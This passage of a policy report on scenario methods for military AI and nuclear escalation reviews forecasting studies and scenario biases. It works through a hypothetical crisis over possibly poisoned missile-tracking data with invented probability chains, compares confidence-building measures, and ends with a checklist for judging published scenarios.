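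This is a clever defence, but it depends on the reader's starting point. A story that makes errors in Blue's data seem more likely than they are may help someone who has never considered them, but it will move someone who already fears the worst from military AI further from the truth. A good storyteller can also make almost any future seem more likely, so the effect doesn't help identify which futures deserve attention.

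Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that, in an experiment, scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. Blue's leaders might likewise respond differently to "the system still tracks 90 per cent of Red's trucks" and "the system has lost 10 per cent of them". But the experiment was about business strategy, where people have more time and less to fear.

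Later trials have had mixed results. In field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), transport experts changed their opinion of an investment according to how it fared in the scenario they had used. After using several scenarios, they preferred more flexible investments. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found in 2019 that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could make their sales forecasts and production decisions worse. These studies suggest that scenarios are better at helping people choose a plan that can cope with several futures than at helping them predict which one will happen.

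The largest test measured accuracy directly. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe a two-year contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Participants estimated the probability of real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

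- Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change or giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent.
- Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence.
- A comparison group received no training.

Each course took about 45 minutes. The researchers scored forecasts by squaring the gap between each probability and what happened, so that 0 was perfect and 2 was the worst possible score. A forecaster who gave an event a 90 per cent chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it did not. Averaging the scores that Mellers and colleagues report for people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts and people in teams gives this picture:

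| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Forecasters given scenario training did better overall than those given no training, but worse than those given probability training. Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week, when people knew little about the question. That would make sense, since imagining more possibilities is most useful before much evidence has arrived. These averages do not correct for forecasters choosing which questions to answer, although the researchers' main comparisons did. The researchers dropped scenario training after the first year, so this trial tested its benefit only once.

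Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls the tournament's training a rare exception. It is encouraging that such a short course had any effect. But the participants learned to build their own scenarios, which is different from reading a polished one by somebody else. They also found out whether they had been right when their questions closed, after about three months on average, whereas people who forecast nuclear crises almost never find out.

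Scenario writers should combine the two kinds of training. Blue's analysts, for example, could look at how often states have attacked after a false alarm or an unexplained fault before asking how the border crisis differs.

### Biases in scenarios about military AI

Johnson lists several weaknesses of fictional scenarios in the article that contains the flash-war story described earlier. He says their hypotheses often cannot be proved wrong, partly because writers seldom work out what each side would want once the fighting had started. He also warns of groupthink and of endings fixed in advance. He thinks writers treat new technology as a *deus ex machina*, a device that appears from nowhere and settles the plot.

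That last worry has good historical support. In a 2022 article, Johnson recalls that many people expected poison gas to transform warfare after its use in the First World War, but it proved less practical than explosives and fairly easy to defend against. Around 2000, many American military thinkers expected networks linking sensors and weapons to do the same, and were also disappointed. But Johnson goes too far when he writes in 2024 that technology is "invariably less impactful" than people expect, because writers can also underrate it. Anyone who assumed in late 2025 that AI would remain poor at breaking into well-defended networks was wrong within about a year. A writer should ask what could defeat a new technology and how long that would take, rather than discount every technology by a fixed amount.

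Groupthink is harder to assess, because discussion can help as well as harm. In the forecasting tournament, teams were more accurate than people working alone. But the researchers had taught team members to criticize each other's reasoning, and the members could see their scores. A panel of experts on nuclear strategy has no such scores from which to learn that all its members are wrong.

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an opponent sees the world as you do. Johnson warns against it in 2022, yet in his 2024 story China answers an American decision-support system with one that works in much the same way. That may be a sound guess about an arms race, but Johnson may also have modelled China on Washington. Thinking hard about the other side is a poor remedy. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong had students predict decisions in nine real conflicts by considering how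 each party saw the situation. The students were right about a third of the time, hardly better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing. When other students played the parties and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. This is some of the best evidence for having a separate team play Red, though none of it comes from a nuclear crisis.

Mirror-imaging is made worse by how unevenly countries publish information. The United States reveals far more about its NC3 than China, Russia or Pakistan does, through congressional testimony, budget documents and the memoirs of former officials. A writer can therefore describe American procedures almost to the minute but has to guess at Chinese ones, and the easiest guess is that they are similar. Johnson notes that many depictions of a war between the United States and China also reflect the American national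 security debate about China, and he says his own 2024 scenarios are less centred on the United States.

People may write or promote scenarios to advance a cause. According to Johnson, American think tanks used *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a high-tech war with China, to argue for speeding up President Obama's shift of attention to Asia. An author with a cause can still write a sound scenario, but vivid writing helps the cause whether or not the evidence supports it, as happened with cyber-doom stories. Johnson himself describes counterfactuals as tools of persuasion. He hopes to use people's tendency to find vivid events plausible "to good effect", by widening their sense of what could happen, but a reader has no way to tell this use of vividness from a lobbyist's.

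Requiring authors to disclose who paid them may not be enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

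The last bias is that writers tend to leave out crises that fade away. None of the five scenarios in Johnson's two articles ends that way. The mildest ends with American and Chinese forces in a more aggressive posture, and another ends with China setting off a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. Johnson explains in 2022 that he had no space for alternatives, which is a common and understandable reason. Editors and readers also have little interest in an article in which an officer checks a radar and the crisis ends. As a result, someone who reads the whole literature will encounter many more nuclear wars than near misses, although the historical record contains only near misses.

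Readers can look for signs of each bias, but few of the countermeasures have been through a direct test:

| Bias | Sign | Countermeasure | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that nothing could refute | Any ending would support the author's view | State in advance which outcome would count against it | Not for scenarios |
| Overrated technology | The system never breaks down, and the enemy has no answer to it | Give the enemy time to respond, and repeat the story with existing technology | Only as part of forecasting courses that warn against predicting too much change |
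| Groupthink | All the reviewers share a profession, an employer or an outlook | Collect written judgments before any discussion, then have the group criticize them | Trained teams forecast better than individuals, but on short-term questions |
| Mirror-imaging | Red has the same fears, procedures and software as Blue | Have separate players decide for Red | Yes, in conflicts that were not nuclear |
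| Reliance on American sources | Washington has named offices and timed procedures, while its rival just "reacts" | Use specialists who read the rival's language, and write two versions of its procedures | No |
| Advocacy | The story ends where the author's or funder's favourite policy would have helped | Disclose interests, and let a critic write another ending | Disclosure, with discouraging results; the critic's ending, no |
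| Missing quiet cases | Every error leads to a crisis, and every crisis to war | Include cases in which people catch the error, and start from how often similar events passed safely | Starting from past frequencies improved forecasts as part of probability training |

"No" in the last column means only that no direct test is well known. A writer may still have good reasons to use the countermeasure. For example, hiring someone who reads Chinese is sensible even if no experiment has tested whether it helps.

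Some of the countermeasures also work against each other. A critic's ending and several quiet cases give readers more stories, and Tetlock's experts overestimated probabilities after exploring many stories in detail. Readers who compare several endings should therefore judge them together, giving them probabilities that add up to a fixed total, instead of rating each ending as they finish it.

### Testing Blue's scenario on its readers

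Blue's analysts don't have to guess how much their story misleads people. Before they circulate it, they can randomly divide some officials who have not seen it into four groups:

| Group | What the officials read | What they estimate, out of 1,000 crises like this one |
|---|---|---|
| Bare outcome | A summary of the border crisis | How often Red orders its missile crews to be ready to launch |
| One story | The summary and the escalatory branch | How often technicians find suspect records, Blue sends aircraft *and* Red gives that order |
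| Two stories | The summary and both branches | The same as for one story |
| Two stories with counts | The summary and both branches | The same, after first estimating how often each step happens |

The officials who read one story are estimating a narrower event than those who see only the summary, so their figure should be lower. Suppose the summary group says 50 in 1,000 and the one-story group says 120. As in Istanbul, the analysts could not tell which figure was closer to the truth. But they would know that officials who read only the escalatory branch give an estimate of the danger that is inconsistent with their colleagues' estimate.

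The analysts can use the results from the other two groups to choose a remedy. If the figure falls to 60 when officials also read the calm branch, the analysts should always send out both branches together. If it falls only when officials count the steps, the analysts should put the questions about each step before the story. If neither helps, they could keep the escalatory branch for people looking for gaps in Blue's plans and leave it out of any briefing on how likely a war is.

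## Turning scenarios into findings, estimates and advice

Blue's analysts now have a written scenario with two endings, a game played by human teams and many runs with language models. When they report to Blue's leaders, each kind of result supports a different kind of claim. The results in this table are hypothetical:

| Result | What the analysts can write | What they cannot write |
|---|---|---|
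| A written scenario in which every step is possible | "Doubt about the tracking picture can lead Red to ready its missiles, even if neither side wants a war" | "Doubt about the tracking picture usually leads to escalation" |
| A controlled game in which 60% of teams that suspected poisoning moved weapons, against 30% of the others | "In this game, suspicion made teams more likely to move weapons" | "Our leaders would move weapons in 60% of such crises" |
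| Language models playing Blue's leaders | "One model took a route to war that we had overlooked" | "Leaders would often take this route" |
| A language model summarizing the tracking picture | "This version left out the technicians' warning in 12 of 100 runs" | "Other models would do the same" |

A written scenario can refute a claim that something is impossible, such as an official's assurance that a tracking error cannot contribute to a nuclear war because a human makes every decision. Like Johnson's stories, it cannot refute a claim that such a war is very unlikely. A scenario that ends calmly also doesn't show that the crisis is safe, because its author could have overlooked another route to war.

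A controlled game can show that one factor changes players' choices, but the percentage who make each choice depends on the players and the script. War on the Rocks points out that even the same players might act differently if they played again. Games are particularly poor at measuring rare choices. If none of 42 teams orders a nuclear strike, the true rate among similar teams could still be about 7 per cent, because a rate that high would produce no strikes in 42 tries about one time in twenty (0.93⁴² ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, analysts would need about 3,000 teams, none of which ordered a strike.

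### Multiplying the links

Blue's leaders will still ask how likely the escalatory branch is. The analysts can show them what an estimate would have to contain. They start from a border crisis like this one and give each link a probability, assuming that all the earlier links have happened. These figures are invented:

| Link | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has corrupted the tracking data | 0.3 | 30% |
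| Technicians find suspect records during the crisis and cannot trace them | 0.5 | 15% |
| Blue sends armed aircraft to search for the trucks | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Red orders its missile crews to be ready to launch | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| One side uses a nuclear weapon | 0.05 | 0.075% |

The product is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.00075, or 0.075 per cent, which is about 1 in 1,300 crises. If such a crisis happened once every five years, the risk from this route would be 0.015 per cent a year.

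The fourth figure has to describe how Red behaves once Blue's aircraft are searching for its missiles. An analyst who based it on Red's behaviour in an average crisis would probably set it too low, and the product would be too small.

People prone to the conjunction fallacy will overestimate the chance of the whole story. But its low probability is not a reason to dismiss the danger, because the crisis could also turn nuclear through a false launch warning, a stray drone or some other route. If there were ten separate routes, each with the same probability as this story, the total would be about 0.75 per cent, or 1 in 133 crises. Over ten such crises, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 7 per cent (1 − 0.9925¹⁰ ≈ 0.07).

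Experts' estimates of real nuclear risk also combine several sources of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* reports that the median expert saw a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, defined as one that kills more than 10 million people. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, put the chance at 1 per cent. According to Open Nuclear Network (2024), which worked on the same study, the experts considered conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely source but spread the risk roughly evenly over five rivalries. An analysis of only one rivalry would therefore leave out most of the risk they saw.

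The analysts should write down all ten routes before adding them up, because it is easy to assume that other routes exist without checking whether they are possible. They should also look for links that the routes share, such as the decision to use a nuclear weapon, which comes at the end of all ten. If 0.05 is ten times too high for that link, the same error probably affects every route, and correcting it lowers the total from 0.75 to 0.075 per cent.

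### Finding the link that matters most

Halving any of the five probabilities halves the product, so in that sense all the links matter equally. But the analysts are more certain about some than about others. They can give each link a plausible range and vary one at a time while keeping the other four at their original values:

| Link | Plausible range | Chance of nuclear use by this route |
|---|---|---|
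| Corrupted data | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.025% to 0.15% |
| Suspect records found | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.045% to 0.12% |
| Armed aircraft sent | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.015% to 0.135% |
| Red's crews ready to launch | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.019% to 0.225% |
| Nuclear weapon used | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.0015% to 0.3% |

The last link affects the estimate most, because varying it across its range changes the result 200-fold. The analysts also have the least evidence about this link. The result is 0.000015 per cent with all five links at their lowest values and 5.2 per cent with all five at their highest. Reporting "0.075 per cent" without this range would make the analysts seem far more certain than they are.

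Real estimates vary at least as widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites an earlier set of estimates that ranged from 0.02 per cent down to 0.000000005 per cent. Carnegie's own study, which asked about specific scenarios, also found extraordinary uncertainty, and attributes it more to deep disagreement about how escalation works than to flaws in forecasting. People disagreed about the most likely paths, about how far the original crisis shapes what follows and, somewhat less, about whether leaders could control a war after the first nuclear use.

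Blue's analysts can use such disagreement by asking several experts to fill in the table separately and comparing their answers link by link. If the experts agree about the aircraft but their estimates of Red's response range from 0.05 to 0.6, the analysts know to spend their remaining time on Red.

Blue's leaders also need to know which links they can change. They have little direct control over the last link but a lot over the third. If a clean backup cut the chance of sending armed aircraft from 0.5 to 0.1, the risk from this route would fall to 0.015 per cent.

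The same calculation can make a good safeguard look harmful. If better checks raised the chance of finding suspect records from 0.5 to 0.9, the product would rise to 0.135 per cent. But the checks would also make Blue's leaders less likely to act unknowingly on a false picture, a risk that belongs to a different route. To judge a safeguard, the analysts have to add up its effects on all the routes.

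### Forecasting questions that somebody can score

The next crisis will not show whether 0.075 per cent was a good estimate, because if it passes without nuclear use, a forecast of 5 per cent will look right too. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

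*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) suggests combining scenarios with forecasts, because a set of scenarios may cover too many futures for leaders to act on, and a forecast may be too narrow to guide strategy. It proposes writing a cluster of short-term forecasting questions for each scenario, so that the answers give early evidence of which future is emerging.

Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from triumph to collapse. Signs of a triumphant China would include Chinese control of a disputed Taiwanese-held island by the end of 2020, economic growth above 10 per cent in 2023, and a Chinese television network overtaking Voice of America among African audiences. The first two did not happen. No single forecast is enough to tell which future is coming, but leaders might reconsider their strategy if most of the forecasts moved in the same direction.

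A good question has to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test: someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will Red become more aggressive?" fails this test. The answer should also help to distinguish between scenarios. If a "yes" is 60 per cent likely on the path to escalation and 20 per cent likely on the calm path, getting a "yes" triples the odds of the escalatory path. If a "yes" is equally likely on both paths, the answer does not help to tell them apart.

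Blue's analysts could ask:

| Question | What a "yes" would suggest |
|---|---|
| By 30 June 2027, will Blue's forces complete a drill in which they replace the tracking system with a clean backup within two hours? | Blue is less likely to send armed aircraft if it finds suspect records |
| Will Blue and Red complete a test call on their crisis line in every month of 2027? | Red is more likely to hear Blue's explanation before it readies its missiles |
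| By 31 December 2028, will the yearbook of an agreed independent institute list at least 20% more mobile launchers for Red than its 2027 edition did? | Red fears for its second strike and is responding by building more missiles |

An analyst who expects an arms race might give the third question an 80 per cent chance of a "yes", while a sceptic gives it 30 per cent. If the answer is "no", the analyst who expected a race scores 1.28 and the sceptic 0.18 on the forecasting tournament's scale, where lower is better. A score on one question could be luck, so the analysts need a record over many questions.

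Researchers should ask for probabilities as numbers rather than words such as "likely". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the broad categories such words imply made them less accurate.

RAND and the forecasting company Metaculus have turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman break scenarios into drivers and observable signals, then turn the signals into forecasting questions. They choose the questions whose answers would be most informative and feed the forecasts back into the scenarios. A surprising answer is a reason to re-examine the scenario's assumptions.

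This procedure cannot make every estimate reliable. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. Some slow changes may be easier to foresee. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists did better than other forecasters on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders.

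Secrecy is another problem, because outsiders will not learn whether Blue's drill succeeded. Blue's government could score forecasts of that internally, but someone would have to keep the records for years. RAND has closed its public forecasting platform and left only an archive. A forecaster with an excellent record on drills and launchers still has not shown skill at predicting nuclear use, the most uncertain step in the scenario.

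### Testing advice across scenarios

Leaders can choose sensible policies without knowing which scenario will happen. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) describes a method used by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND. They ask which actions today would serve long-term interests across many possible futures, rather than what the future will bring. Blue could apply a simple version by asking whether a measure helps in most of the six cases and does harm in none.

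The 2023 exercise on AI in nuclear command produced a lot of advice to test. Wehsener and colleagues sorted the players' proposals for confidence-building measures into four groups. Such measures are steps that rivals take to reduce suspicion and avoid misunderstandings. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) note that the measures are often voluntary and easier to change than treaties, which suits a fast-moving technology. They also note that states are reluctant to reveal much about their capabilities.

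The four groups are too broad to test, so the table includes one specific measure from each. The fifth row is a simple version of CSET's call for restraint in attacking AI systems. A dash means little or no effect.

| Measure | Suspected poisoning | Hidden trucks | False launch | Harmless-looking moves | Stray drones | Stolen picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use: no AI-controlled drones near the border | May harm | – | – | – | Helps | – |
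| Standards and norms: no poisoning of safety-critical data | Helps | – | – | – | – | – |
| Communication: a secure crisis line | Helps | – | – | – | Helps | – |
| Shared knowledge: an exchange of findings on how AI systems fail | Helps | – | Helps | May harm | – | – |
| Restraint: no attacks on each other's AI systems | Helps | May harm | – | Helps | Helps | Helps |

None of the measures passes. Restraint comes closest because it helps in four cases, assuming that Red is the attacker and keeps its promise. But it could do harm in the hidden-trucks case, because disguising a truck so that Blue's AI misses it is also an attack on an AI system. Red would have to give up the disguise, and would then have more reason to fire early.

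CSET limits its call to operations that carry significant escalation risks, which leaves room for an exception. Blue and Red could promise not to break into each other's systems or poison their data, while remaining free to hide their own weapons. This promise would do no harm in the hidden-trucks case, but it would no longer help with the harmless-looking moves, where Red misleads Blue's software only by how it moves its forces. Red may also ask for something in return for leaving alone a system that tracks its missiles. An agreement to protect both sides' early-warning systems would be an easier first step, because neither side benefits if the other wrongly detects an attack.

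The other measures also need changes. A ban on all AI-controlled drones would stop Blue from using unarmed ones to search for the trucks, so Blue might send armed aircraft with crews instead. Banning only armed AI-controlled drones would avoid this. Exchanging findings could teach Red how to fool Blue's software. The players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise saw a similar danger in sharing too much about testing, though the technical experts thought states could agree on standards without revealing sensitive methods. In the false-launch case, Blue could also train its leaders to doubt the satellites as well as the radars.

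The crisis line is less useful in the false-launch case than in the stray-drone case. Red would deny launching missiles whether or not it had launched them, so its denial gives Blue almost no information. With stray drones, Blue can tell Red where they are and invite Red to shoot them down, an offer an attacker would be unlikely to make.

Together, the narrower promise of restraint, the crisis line and the training help in four of the six cases and harm in none. But this result depends on which cases the analysts chose. Adding three more stories about drones would make the crisis line look better without teaching the analysts anything new. Almost any measure does harm in some imaginable scenario, so the analysts have to ask how serious the harm would be and whether they can remove it, as they did with the exception for disguise.

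The table also assumes that governments will adopt the measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which professional forecasters estimate how likely such measures are to succeed. In the study of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, participants judged that six policies would together halve the risk. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* reports that crisis-communication networks and fail-safe reviews, which look for ways nuclear systems could go wrong, scored highest. These judgments cover all nuclear dangers, so they do not conflict with the finding that a crisis line helps in only two of Blue's cases.

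### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China announced that they had agreed on two measures of this kind: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The channel fits the exercise's group of communication measures, and the dialogue could lead to shared knowledge. The passages on AI contain no limits on its use, no norm against poisoning data and no promise of restraint.

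Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes the channel as still a concept and says the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

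If governments only have to report confirmed attacks, Blue would not call about the suspect records until its technicians had traced them, and its aircraft could have left by then. In the false-launch case, a channel that takes an hour to reach the right official would be too slow. Negotiators could go through such cases and write down who would call whom, when and with what information. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis happens.

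Wehsener and colleagues included a hotline for AI incidents among their measures in 2023, but that does not show that their exercise influenced the agreement. Hotlines are an old idea, and Shoker and colleagues listed them too. Huxiu suggests a different cause, noting that CNN revealed the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese negotiators met. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) shows that the two presidents had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue. News coverage in September cannot explain that decision, although officials may have known about the incident earlier. To show that an exercise influenced an agreement, researchers would need drafts, memos or accounts from the negotiators.

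### A checklist for published scenarios

Readers can ask these questions about scenarios involving any military AI system. Few published scenarios will get a "yes" to every question, and a "no" usually means that the scenario supports a weaker claim than its author makes.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the author state which belief or policy the scenario tests, and what would count against it? | Read the scenario as an illustration and not as a test |
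| Would the attacker choose this attack over an easier one? | Substitute the easier attack and see whether the story changes |
| Have specialists checked that the attack is possible, and does the author give the date? | Treat the attack as an assumption and look for newer evidence |
| Does each step follow from what the people in the story know at that moment? | Stop at the first step that does not, and treat the rest as unsupported |
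| Can the leaders wait, check the data or call the other side? | Add the missing option and ask why they would not take it |
| Does the opponent have its own aims, fears and procedures? | Ask someone who knows that country to make its decisions |
| Does the author compare the story with a version without the attack or without AI? | Do not blame the attack or the AI for the outcome |
| Do the conclusions fit the kind of evidence? | Replace "would" with "could" and see how much of the argument is left |
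| If the author gives a probability, does each link have its own figure and range? | Ignore the number |
| Could someone check any part of the reasoning by a stated date? | Write a question that somebody could score |
| Has the author tested the recommended policy in other scenarios and looked for harm? | Treat the policy as an idea to examine |
| Does the author disclose who paid for the work and who benefits from its advice? | Look for a critic's version before relying on it |
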